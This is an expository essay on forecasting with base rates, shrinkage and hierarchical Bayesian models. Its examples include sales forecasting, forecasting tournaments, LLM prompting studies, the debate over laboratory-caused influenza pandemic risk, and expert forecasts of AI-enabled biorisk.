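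s²(1 − 2br + b²),

which is smallest when b = r. Using the class average alone (b = 0) gives an error of s², and accepting the guess as it stands (b = 1) gives 2s²(1 − r). So when r is below 0.5, the publisher would do better to ignore the expert than to believe the guess outright, although using a little of it is better still.

Finding r is hard. A publisher with records of old guesses can calculate it. Otherwise, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often the expert could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If the answer is 80%, a very crude estimate of r is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. If guesses and sales both followed a bell curve, getting 80% of pairs right would instead imply a correlation of about 0.81 and a forecast of nearly 10,500. People can also overrate their own record, because they remember the times a strong hunch came true.

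Kahneman and Tversky acknowledge that this method will hardly ever predict a runaway bestseller, but they argue that anyone who tries to catch the few exceptional cases with fallible guesses will also mislabel many ordinary ones. Missing a disaster can do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a good reason to take precautions even when a disaster is unlikely, but not a reason to raise its estimated probability.

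### A test on retail buyers

Kahneman and Tversky said that nobody had evaluated their procedure systematically. *Heuristics and Biases in the Intuitive Projection of Retail Sales* (Cox and Summers, 1987) tested its central idea on department-store buyers, who often have to reorder a new style after only a week of sales. If one of ten shirt styles takes 24% of the first week's sales, it is probably a popular style that also had some luck, so its share is likely to fall towards the average of 10%.

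In one study, 31 buyers saw the first week's sales of 12 handbag styles and forecast sales for each of the next three weeks. On average, their forecasts for those weeks moved each style's share of sales only 5%, 15% and 20% of the way back to the average share. In 11 sets of real sales records for similar goods, the correlations between the first week and the next three were 0.57, 0.49 and 0.48, so the buyers should have moved the shares about 43%, 51% and 52% of the way. Only two buyers mentioned anything like luck in the first week.

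Ten other buyers then forecast real sales of 12 blouse styles, and the formula's average error was 9–16% smaller than theirs, depending on where r came from. The weakest version took r from the previous year's blouses, whose sales in the first two weeks happened to have a correlation of 0.95. That version did worse than the buyers in the first week of the forecast. A single past case can evidently give a bad r, and Cox and Summers tested only one line of blouses. Still, the intuitions of experienced professionals doing a familiar task were much too extreme.

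### Training in forecasting tournaments

The largest experiments on teaching people to use base rates come from the Good Judgment Project, a university team in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years. Each year, volunteers could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers either to a training module that took less than an hour or to a control group without training.

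The probability training taught people to look for reference classes, average independent estimates, use statistical models and watch for common biases. In the first year, trained forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the controls, a 10% improvement. These scores run from 0 to 2, so they are double those on the scale used earlier. The gains in the next three years were 12%, 6% and 7%. People were randomly assigned to the training, so it probably caused most of the improvement. However, the analysis left out anyone who answered 30 questions or fewer, which could bias the comparison if training affected who kept forecasting.

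But these gains don't show that base rates were the useful part of the training. In the first year, a third group got scenario training instead, which taught them to question assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. This is closer to a mechanism argument, and it improved scores by 11%. In every year, trained forecasters also revised their forecasts more often, which seems to explain part of their advantage in some years.

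More direct evidence about base rates comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which principles lay behind each forecast. They ticked "comparison classes" for 580 of their 6,714 explanations. Forecasts with that box ticked had an average standardised Brier score of 0.17, compared with 0.37 for those with no box ticked and 0.49 for those from the control group. Lower scores are better, and standardising allows for some questions being harder than others. When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten principles together, only comparison classes had a statistically significant link to better accuracy.

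This result is a correlation, because the use of comparison classes wasn't randomly assigned. Better forecasters may have ticked the box more often, or people may have ticked it when a good class was easy to find. Explanations that mentioned post-mortems had the worst score, 1.04, probably because people hold post-mortems after bad forecasts. The analysis also treated explanations as independent even when the same person wrote many of them, which makes the link look more certain than it is. The experiments therefore provide good evidence that a short course helps, but weaker evidence that thinking about comparison classes is the reason.

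### Managers who adjust a company's forecast

Businesses routinely combine statistical forecasts with judgement, and they soon find out what sold. In *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, Blattberg and Hoch (1990) compared statistical models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations. The combination beat both the model and the manager in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. They also assessed a simple rule, "50% model + 50% manager".

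The arithmetic of shrinkage may explain why such a crude rule can work. In the publisher's case, averaging the raw guess with the class average (b = 0.5) gives an expected squared error of s²(1.25 − r). This is lower than the error from the class average alone whenever r is above 0.25, and lower than the error from the raw guess alone whenever r is below 0.75. A forecaster who knows only that the expert is neither useless nor excellent can therefore do fairly well by averaging the two. A real statistical model uses more information than a class average, so these exact limits won't apply when the expert's guess is combined with one.

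In most companies, though, managers see the computer's forecast before they change it. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues studied this in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), using data from three manufacturers (of drugs, food and household products) and one retailer. They collected about 66,000 computer forecasts of product sales, the final forecasts after any adjustment, and the actual sales. Managers had adjusted more than 12,000 of the computer forecasts. The table shows average errors as a percentage of actual sales, excluding extreme values.

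| Adjustment | Average error, computer | Average error, adjusted | Median error, computer | Median error, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

Downward adjustments improved accuracy everywhere. Upward adjustments increased the average error, although at the manufacturers they reduced the median error, so a minority of very bad adjustments caused most of the increase there. About a third of the manufacturers' upward adjustments, and half of the retailer's, went in the wrong direction. Optimism about promotions is one likely reason. The retailer's staff also often confused a forecast of demand with a decision about how much to stock, so some of their errors may not have been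 failures of prediction.

Larger upward adjustments were also more likely to go in the right direction. For the retailer, 61% of the larger half did so, compared with 36% of the smaller half. For the manufacturers, the figures were 74% and 55%. The researchers suggest that managers make large changes only when they have reliable information, such as a confirmed promotion. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), also concluded that larger adjustments tended to help more and that small ones often made forecasts worse. Adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies.

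The working paper also tested several remedies on later data that the researchers had set aside. One was Blattberg and Hoch's rule of averaging the computer's forecast with the manager's, which here halves each adjustment because the managers had already seen the computer's forecast. For the retailer's upward adjustments, this reduced the average error from 47.7% to 38.5%, but ignoring the adjustments would have reduced it to 30.3%. Halving the retailer's downward adjustments raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%. Cancelling the smallest half of all adjustments didn't help, even though many of them went the wrong way, because the mistakes that added most to the error were large ones.

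The best remedy overall was to estimate from past results how much weight to give each company's upward and downward adjustments. With these weights, the error for the retailer's upward adjustments fell to 27.4%, lower than the error of either the managers or the computer alone. This method is close to what Kahneman and Tversky recommended, but it uses records instead of a guess about r. The right weights differed by company and by direction of adjustment, so an average from other firms would be a poor substitute. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2024) later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of products.

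### The broken leg

Sometimes a single fact should override a base rate almost completely. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts very well whether a man will go to the cinema. If you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula, because it doesn't take broken legs into account.

Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that he will go out, which is odds of 9 to 1. News can lower this to 1% only if it is nearly 900 times more likely when he is going to stay at home than when he is going out. A broken leg may well be evidence that strong, because it is easy to verify and it is obvious how it would keep him at home. But if the news is that he had a tiring day, and that is twice as likely when he stays at home, the chance that he goes out falls only to 82%.

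But people often override the formula for a tiring day as though the man had broken his leg. A forecaster might correctly override it on two evenings when the man really can't go out, but also override it on ten ordinary evenings because of some detail that seems important. If the formula would have been right on nine of those ten evenings, the forecaster is right on only one. Overall, the overrides gain two correct forecasts and lose eight.

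Kahneman and Tversky suggest that false exceptions are so common partly because a case seems more unusual the more you know about it and the more involved in it you are. People also give a lot of weight to details of the case even when these are scanty and unreliable. In one of their experiments, people who saw a single B grade predicted about the same class standing as people who saw an A and a C, but were much more confident despite having less information. Lack of feedback probably makes this worse. At the companies Fildes and colleagues studied, managers couldn't explain their past adjustments from their notes, and no company reviewed why so many had gone the wrong way.

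Some psychologists objected to using base rates for individuals. In the 1940s, Gordon Allport called it a "fatal non-sequitur" to conclude that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of similar delinquents do. Someone who knows more about the person might make a better forecast than the base rate, but this needs testing, and experts don't always do better. In an early comparison of parole forecasts, psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than a simple tally of favourable factors at predicting who would succeed, but much less accurate at predicting who would fail. They also left many cases undecided.

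Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies were highly confident that the country had weapons of mass destruction, and it turned out to have none. Chang and colleagues note that the analysts recorded no discussion of base rates. About 13% of all countries had such weapons, and about 17% of those in the Middle East. These figures couldn't have settled whether Iraq had them, especially since it had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. But raising the probability from 13% to 95% requires evidence more than 100 times as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. Starting from the base rate would at least have prompted analysts to ask whether their evidence was that strong.

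### Telling language models to start from a base rate

Researchers can ask the same AI language model the same forecasting question with and without an instruction to use a base rate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 prompts and a plain control prompt on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 100 yes/no questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. In one prompt, they told the model to start with the historical frequency of similar events and then adjust for the particular case.

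The base-rate prompt improved the Brier score by 0.011, compared with typical scores of a little over 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale. Only one prompt did better, with a gain of 0.014, and it also relied on frequencies. Neither gain was statistically significant in the main analysis, which allowed for differences between questions and models. In a simpler analysis that ignored those differences, both gains were significant, and the base-rate prompt's gain was 0.016. Telling models to consider several reference classes improved the score by only 0.004.

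A prompt that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made scores worse by 0.030, a significant difference in both analyses. It also moved forecasts further from 50% than any other prompt did, so the models may have updated too strongly on weak evidence. In a second study, combining the base-rate prompt with an instruction to reason step by step gave no gain. Base rates were among the more promising ideas, but the benefit was small and uncertain. The base-rate prompt didn't supply a historical frequency, so the models had to recall or invent one.

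Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, built a system in which several AI agents search the news and make separate forecasts. On a standard set of questions, it matched superforecasters, people selected for their high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The researchers list excessive reliance on a wrong base rate as one reason individual runs were unstable. When they asked a model to read and weigh all the forecasts, the result was less accurate than a simple average, because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Having it search for facts that might resolve the disagreements, often including a base rate, worked better. Much as with the companies' managers, judgement seems to add more when it brings in new information than when it only reweighs what is already there.

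### From repeated forecasts to unique events

Tournament forecasters build up a record across many questions, so we can measure their skill even though each event, such as a particular missile test or election, happens only once. But tournament questions usually resolve within a year, and sales forecasts within a month. It is much less clear that we can use a record on such questions to judge how far to trust someone's argument about a technology that may cause an accident in ten years.

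Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give a range they are 98% sure contains the true value, the truth typically falls outside it more than 25% of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were not overconfident in this way, which Kahneman and Tversky attribute to repetition and prompt feedback. People who forecast new technologies get little of either, so they are probably overconfident too, though nobody can say by how much.

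The direction of the bias may not carry over either. Sales managers were too optimistic about sales, but a company may want to play down the risks of its product, while a campaigner may want to stress them. Brier scores are also poor at comparing forecasts of rare disasters. If no accident happens, a forecast of 2% scores only 0.0004 worse than a forecast of 0.1%, so a tournament could easily fail to distinguish forecasters who disagree by a factor of 20.

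Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some problems, such as predicting when leukaemia will be cured, are "essentially unique" and have little or no relevant base rate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point out that people can still use Bayesian methods to express a degree of belief in such cases. However, the resulting probability doesn't show how much to trust it. Sometimes it helps to estimate a different quantity. The costs of two unrelated inventions may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets can still be comparable, because the same planning habits affect both.

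The same method could help with the example of a 2% base rate and a mechanism argument for 40%. A forecaster could look for similar arguments, rather than similar technologies, and count how often the predicted accident happened. For probabilities, this count determines how far to move from the base rate towards the argument's estimate. A correlation would be the wrong measure because even perfectly calibrated probabilities can have a low correlation with yes/no outcomes. If accidents followed 10% of comparable arguments for 40%, in fields where the base rate was also about 2%, the forecaster should move (10 − 2) / (40 − 2), or about a fifth of the way, from 2% towards 40%. The count would have to include forgotten warnings as well as famous ones, since people are more likely to remember the warnings that came true.

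## Laboratory-caused pandemics and hierarchical Bayesian estimates

In 2014 and 2015, scientists published two estimates of the risk that a certain kind of influenza research would start a pandemic. The estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million. The research had produced strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-ins for humans. The researchers agreed to pause this work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments, which give a pathogen a new ability such as spreading more easily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

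### Two estimates of one risk

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from a base rate. US laboratories handling "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on an official danger list, had reported four accidental infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year), so the rate was about 0.2% per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied this by the chance that one infected worker would set off a global outbreak, which they put at 5–60% based on several models, and got a pandemic risk of 0.01–0.1% per laboratory-year. The first factor is a frequency, but the second comes from a mechanism argument because nobody has a count of infected workers who started pandemics.

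They said that their figure might be too high, since most of this work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It might also be too low. The 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels, which dilutes the rate, and some countries have weaker standards than the United States. They put the death toll of such a pandemic at between 2 million and 1.4 billion. (The inputs they list actually multiply to between about 17 million and 1.6 billion.)

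Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied that records from ordinary laboratories are a poor guide to his own, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the infections reported over 70,000 person-years of access to the registered laboratories involved a virus, so he took the rate for viruses to be below one infection in that time. He then reduced this rate for each precaution at Erasmus MC, and also reduced the 5–60% chance of spread.

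| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Risk divided by | Reply from Lipsitch and Inglesby |
|---|---|---|
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Some strains have no licensed vaccine |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Helps only if somebody notices the exposure |
| Vaccinated and treated people shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more realistic, and only if staff notice in time |
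| Quarantine | 100 | The number is arbitrary, and quarantine also depends on noticing |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments were meant to show what could spread in people |

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so Fouchier expected less than one infection in a million years, and less than one in 33 billion years that spread to someone else. He noted that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old. His estimates were about 2,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's for the infection rate and 20,000 times lower for the chance of spread.

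In their reply, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, objected first to the way he had handled the absence of viral infections. If the true rate is p per laboratory-year, the chance of seeing none in n laboratory-years is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. Seeing none in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with any rate up to 3/2,044, or 0.15%, which is hardly lower than the 0.2% they had used. They also considered person-years of access a bad measure, because some people with access spend very little time in the laboratory. At the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which counted hours actually worked, staff had three infections in 634,500 hours. That is about 1% per full-time year, some 700 times the rate from which Fouchier started. (These records run from 1982 to 2003, and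 Fouchier preferred recent data because safety practices have improved.)

Lipsitch and Inglesby also accused him of double counting. Many of the workers on whom the 0.2% figure is based had received vaccines and prompt treatment, so the figure already partly reflects these protections.

The most damaging objection, though, is that one event can defeat several precautions at once. In three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent dangerous material out of a high-containment laboratory because they wrongly believed it was safe, so the people who received it had no reason to take precautions. If one infection in 100 happens this way, or goes unnoticed for some other reason, the reductions for treatment and quarantine don't apply to it. The overall chance of spread is then at least 100 times what Fouchier calculated, even if his numbers are right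 for the other 99. Multiplying the factors is valid only if each one is conditional on the failure of the others.

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended by citing Ord and colleagues' argument that a tiny calculated risk may be smaller than the chance that the calculation is wrong. Fouchier's figures imply a risk of at most about 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year. If there is a one in a thousand chance that his model is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is the 0.01% at the bottom of his critics' range, the total risk is about one in ten million, more than 3,000 times his figure. Averaging the two sides' estimates doesn't settle much, because the result depends heavily on the method. If we take the middle of each side's range on a logarithmic scale, an equally weighted linear pool gives about 0.016% per laboratory-year and a logarithmic pool about 0.000005%.

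Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, looked at all such research rather than one laboratory. If each of n laboratories has a yearly probability P of letting an infection into the community, the probability of at least one such escape in y years is

1 − (1 − P)^(yn).

For 30 laboratories over 10 years, this probability is 45% at a rate of 0.2%, 5.8% at the 0.02% Klotz guessed for a very careful laboratory, and 0.03% at Fouchier's one in a million. Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, answered that only slightly more than a handful of laboratories did this work, all with rigorous precautions. He did not publish a new total, but he agreed that his factor of 10 for containment was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some strains, and that safety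 equipment cannot stop somebody from deliberately removing a virus.

### Estimating a rate from no events

A Bayesian model can combine a mechanism argument with a record that contains no events. If laboratory-caused pandemics occur independently at an unknown average rate of λ per year, the number in T years follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing k of them is proportional to λ^k e^(−λT).

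The forecaster also needs a prior distribution, which describes what they believed about λ before looking at the record. A gamma distribution is convenient because its density has the same form, λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). The number a is called the shape, and the mean is a/b. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the record gives

λ^(a+k−1) e^(−(b+T)λ),

which is another gamma distribution. So the forecaster only has to add the observed events to a and the observed years to b, and the new mean is (a + k)/(b + T). The prior has the same effect as having already seen a events in b years.

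The Jeffreys prior is a standard choice for people who want to assume very little. For a Poisson rate, it has a = 0.5 and b = 0. After 50 years without an event, the mean is 0.5/50, or 1% a year. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.001% to 5%, and the median is 0.45%. The prior also gives the same 1% for any kind of event that has not happened in 50 years, including events far less plausible than a laboratory-caused pandemic.

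A forecaster with a mechanism argument can use it to set a better prior. Ten laboratories at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would produce a pandemic risk of 0.1% a year. A prior with that mean and a shape of 0.5 has a b of 500, so the argument counts for as much as 500 years of observation. After 50 years without a laboratory-caused pandemic, the mean is 0.5/550, or about 0.09%. With one such pandemic in that time, it would be 1.5/550, or 0.27%.

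The shape determines how far the record can move the estimate:

| Prior | Mean after 50 years with no event | Mean after 50 years with one event |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 1% | 3% |
| Mean 0.1%, shape 0.05 | 0.05% | 1.05% |
| Mean 0.1%, shape 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.27% |
| Mean 0.1%, shape 5 | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Each result is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency k/T, with a weight of T/(b + T) on the frequency. With a shape of 0.5, that weight is 50/550, or 9%. This is the same shrinkage that Kahneman and Tversky recommended for book sales, but here the weight comes from the length of the record and the strength of the prior. The forecaster still has to choose the shape, and people find it much harder to say how sure they are of a rate than to estimate the rate itself.

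A single gamma distribution also handles a very confident argument badly. Six laboratories at Fouchier's highest figure would cause a pandemic about once in 5.5 billion years. With this as the prior mean and a shape of 0.5, one pandemic would raise the estimate to about once in 1.9 billion years. Anybody who saw such a pandemic would conclude that the calculation was wrong. The prior should allow for that, for example by putting 99.9% probability on Fouchier's rate and 0.1% on a rate of 0.1% a year. After one pandemic, the higher rate would then have more than 99.9% of the probability.

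### Whether to count 1977

So it matters a lot whether the number of past events is zero or one, and that depends on an influenza outbreak that scientists still argue about. In May 1977 an H1N1 virus appeared in northeast China and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had met nearly the same virus before it disappeared in the 1950s. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compared it with strains from around 1950 and found only four differences among the 566 amino acids of a surface protein. Influenza viruses normally change much faster, so this one had probably spent the intervening years in a freezer.

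CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014) called a laboratory accident the most likely explanation and said that even Vincent Racaniello, a virologist who supported the research, shared this view. Racaniello's blog, virology.ws, agreed that the virus probably came from a laboratory but said there was "zero evidence" of an accident and that a clinical trial was equally likely. Fouchier argued that nobody knows what happened and that an escape in 1977, when containment was limited, would in any case reveal little about modern laboratories.

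Rozo and Gronvall considered a vaccine trial more plausible than a single laboratory accident as the source of the 1977 influenza virus. Researchers in the Soviet Union and China were testing live influenza vaccines in the 1960s and 1970s, and a swine flu scare in 1976 had renewed interest in H1N1. Many samples of the 1977 virus grew poorly at higher temperatures, which is typical of viruses weakened for a vaccine. A former director of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences told a colleague privately that the virus came from trials on several thousand military recruits. The World Health Organization ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but only because the laboratories concerned said they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time.

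More recent work has strengthened the case for a laboratory origin of some kind. Havens, Kosakovsky Pond and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of natural selection preceding human viral epidemics and pandemics*, looked for signs of unusual evolution in viruses just before they caused outbreaks. According to UC San Diego's *Recent Pandemic Viruses Jumped to Humans Without Prior Adaptation*, only the 1977 virus, among the outbreaks studied, had a pattern of mutations like that of viruses grown in laboratories. Zimmer (2026) quotes Gronvall, who took the result as further evidence of a failed vaccine, and the disease ecologist James Lloyd-Smith, who warned that available samples capture only a fraction of a virus's evolution. But *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* classifies 1977 as an accidental release during laboratory activities, so the same outbreak can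 appear as a laboratory accident in one data set and as something else in another.

These disagreements are partly about which rate to estimate. If the question is how often research of any kind causes a pandemic, a vaccine trial counts, and the estimate with the mechanism-based prior is 0.27%. If the question is how often a virus escapes from a high-containment laboratory and causes a pandemic, the 1977 case probably doesn't count, and the estimate is 0.09%. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that the 1977 case belongs in the class can average the two estimates to get 0.18%. With the Jeffreys prior, the estimate ranges from 1% to 3%, depending on the same choice.

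The choice of start date can also bias the estimate. A 50-year record that begins in 1977 includes the outbreak by only months, and choosing that date because of the outbreak would overstate the rate. Extending the record to 100 years lowers the estimate with one event from 3% to 1.5% under the Jeffreys prior, but only from 0.27% to 0.25% under the mechanism-based prior.

COVID-19 raises the same problem. Zimmer reports that an expert group appointed by the World Health Organization favoured an animal origin, while the director of the US National Institutes of Health said he was certain that the virus came from a laboratory. Havens and colleagues found no sign that the virus had evolved in a laboratory. Their method would detect a virus that scientists had grown for a long time, but would presumably miss a natural virus that escaped soon after collection. If COVID-19 were counted as well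 as 1977, the estimate that uses the mechanism-based prior would rise to 2.5/550, or 0.45%.

### Borrowing from related records

The argument over bacteria and viruses was also about reference classes. Lipsitch and Inglesby applied a rate based on bacterial infections to a virus, which statisticians call complete pooling. Fouchier used only the record for viruses, an approach called no pooling. A hierarchical model falls between the two. It assumes that the groups' rates come from a common distribution, so the bacterial record informs the estimate for viruses to the extent that rates are similar across groups.

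Suppose the groups' infection rates follow a common gamma distribution with a mean of 0.2% per laboratory-year, and no virus infections were recorded in 2,044 laboratory-years. If the distribution's shape parameter is 0.5, so that rates vary widely between groups, the estimate for viruses is 0.02%. With a shape of 5 it is 0.11%, and with a shape of 50, when all groups have nearly the same rate, it is 0.18%. All three estimates are somewhat too low, because many of the 2,044 laboratory-years had nothing to do with viruses. Fouchier and his critics could have expressed their disagreement as one about the shape parameter.

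With enough groups, the data can determine the shape. Imagine five kinds of accident, each with a record of 100 years, and counts of 0, 4, 4, 5 and 7. The average is 4. If all five had the same true rate, chance alone would produce a variance of about 4. When the rates themselves follow a gamma distribution with shape a, the expected variance is

mean + mean²/a.

The variance of these counts is 6.5, so mean²/a is about 2.5 and a is about 6.4. The group's mean rate is 4% a year, so b is 6.4/0.04, or 160 years. The estimate for the kind of accident that has never happened is 6.4/(160 + 100), or about 2.5% a year. The estimate for the kind that happened seven times is 5.2% instead of 7%. Pulling each estimate part of the way towards the group average is called partial pooling.

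Now suppose the counts were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. The average is still 4, but the variance is 32.5, so a is about 0.56 and b about 14 years. The estimate for the accident that has never happened falls to 0.5%, although its record is the same, because the other four kinds now differ so much from one another that they are a poor guide to it. Five groups are too few to estimate a variance well, so a full hierarchical model would put a prior on a and b and average over the plausible values.

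Muehlhauser advised combining several reference classes but left their weights to judgement. In a hierarchical model, the scatter of the rates determines how much each class counts, although somebody still has to decide which classes to include. For laboratory-caused pandemics, almost every conceivable class has had no events or perhaps one. When nearly all the counts are zero, their variance provides almost no information about the shape of the distribution of rates, so the result depends on the prior for that shape.

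Years without an event are weak evidence even for choosing between two specific rates. The chance of 50 years without an event is e^(−0.5), or 61%, at a rate of 1% a year, and e^(−0.05), or 95%, at 0.1% a year. The ratio is about 1.6, so someone who began with equal weights on the two rates would end with 39% on the higher one and 61% on the lower one. Their estimate would fall from 0.55% a year to 0.45%. Shifting the odds by a factor of 20 would take about 330 years without an event. One event in the 50 years would shift them by a factor of 6.4 toward the higher rate, which is why the argument about 1977 matters more than decades in which nothing happened. Fifty years without an event shift the odds between a rate of 0.1% and Fouchier's rate by only 5%.

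Laboratory infections happen more often than pandemics, so researchers can use records of them to test part of a mechanism argument much sooner. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish its incidents by biosafety level, so that researchers could divide them by the right number of laboratory-years. Better records would reduce the uncertainty in the first factor of both calculations, but would reduce it less for the chance that an infection spreads.

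### Carrying the record back into the mechanism

Bayesian melding is a method for forecasters who have both a mechanism model and some direct knowledge of the quantity it predicts. David Poole and Adrian Raftery introduced it in 2000, with the bowhead whale population as one example. *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2021) describes and extends the method.

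The forecaster first puts a probability distribution on each input to the model. For a laboratory pandemic, the inputs could be the yearly chance of an infection and the chance that an infection spreads. Running the model many times, with inputs drawn from these distributions, produces a distribution for the output, the yearly chance of a pandemic. The forecaster also writes down a second distribution for the same output from direct knowledge, such as a base rate, without using the model. These two distributions will usually conflict, and the forecaster merges them with a logarithmic pool:

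pooled density ∝ (density from the model)^α × (direct density)^(1−α),

where α is the weight on the model. The last step is to carry the pooled distribution back to the inputs. Each combination of inputs gets more weight if the pooled distribution gives its output more probability than the model alone did, and less weight if the reverse is true. If there are new data on the inputs or the output, the forecaster can then update on them by Bayes' rule in the usual way.

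Suppose the median is 0.1% for the yearly chance of infection and 10% for the chance of spread, so the model's median for a pandemic is 0.01% a year. The direct estimate is ten times lower, at 0.001%. Suppose also that all the distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, that the two inputs are equally uncertain, and that the model's output is as uncertain as the direct estimate. With α = 0.5, the pooled median is about 0.0032%, 3.2 times lower than the model's. When the forecaster adjusts the inputs to match, each takes half of the change on the logarithmic scale. The chance of infection falls to 0.056% and the chance of spread to 5.6%, and their product is again about 0.0032%. If one input had been much more uncertain than the other, it would have taken most of the change.

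Averaging the two final probabilities would have left the inputs unchanged, so the forecaster's pandemic risk would not have matched their own estimates of infection and spread. Melding keeps these consistent, but it doesn't show which input was wrong. It adjusts each input according to how uncertain the forecaster said it was.

De Carvalho and colleagues wanted to learn α from data instead of fixing it. One of their tests used a 1978 outbreak of H1N1 influenza at an English boarding school, soon after the virus had reappeared, in which 512 of 763 boys became ill. The researchers used a standard epidemic model in which boys move from susceptible to infected to recovered, with a transmission rate β and a recovery rate γ. The ratio β/γ is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. Vague distributions for β and γ implied an extremely wide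 distribution for the reproduction number. The direct distribution, which came from a review of earlier influenza outbreaks, gave a value of about 1.5, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.05.

The school's outbreak was much faster than that. When the researchers ignored the direct distribution (α = 1), they estimated a reproduction number of 3.0. With equal weights, the estimate was lower and the model predicted fewer infections than the school had recorded. They then gave α a uniform prior between 0 and 1 and updated it with the outbreak data. Its mean rose to 0.77, shifting weight from past outbreaks to the epidemic model, and the estimated reproduction number lay between those from the two fixed weights. This shift was in the right direction because the boys were too young to have any immunity to the virus, which made past outbreaks a misleading reference class.

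Even so, the 95% interval for α ran from 0.21 to 0.99. A complete epidemic that clearly conflicted with the base rate showed which source deserved more weight, but how much more remained very uncertain. In the whale example, the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.91, and changing α barely changed the population estimates.

The researchers also simulated cases with five experts, one of whom was right, and found that the data did not always give that expert the most weight. In one simulation, the true probability was 50%. When experts were weighted by how well they had predicted ten observations, the one who was right got 71% of the weight, but the pooled estimate was 31%. Another expert had a weight of under 10% but pulled the estimate down because they were very sure that the answer was near 20%, and a narrow distribution has a strong influence in a logarithmic pool. With 100 observations, the pooled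 estimate was 51%.

De Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the weights can be learned when the sources disagree substantially and the data can show which is closer. They argue that failures to learn the weights are mostly harmless, since one common cause is data so informative that any weights lead to nearly the same answer. This is reassuring in the whale case, but the weights for laboratory-caused pandemics are hard to learn because the data are too weak to favour either source, and the choice of α can then change the answer a great deal.

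### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

When a mechanism is new, forecasters can also estimate how much the risk would change if a particular step became easier. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This category includes deliberate attacks as well as accidents, so it is broader than the one Lipsitch, Inglesby and Fouchier argued about.

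The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The institute then asked what the risk would be if AI models had reached certain abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. The median estimate rose to 1.5%. It fell to 0.4% when the experts also assumed safeguards on the AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

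A forecaster can combine such answers in a linear pool, using the probability that the ability exists as the weight. Someone who accepted the experts' medians and gave the ability a 25% chance of existing in a particular year would put that year's risk without further safeguards at 0.6% (0.25 × 1.5% + 0.75 × 0.3%). Researchers can test the models, so this weight, unlike most in this section, doesn't have to remain a guess.

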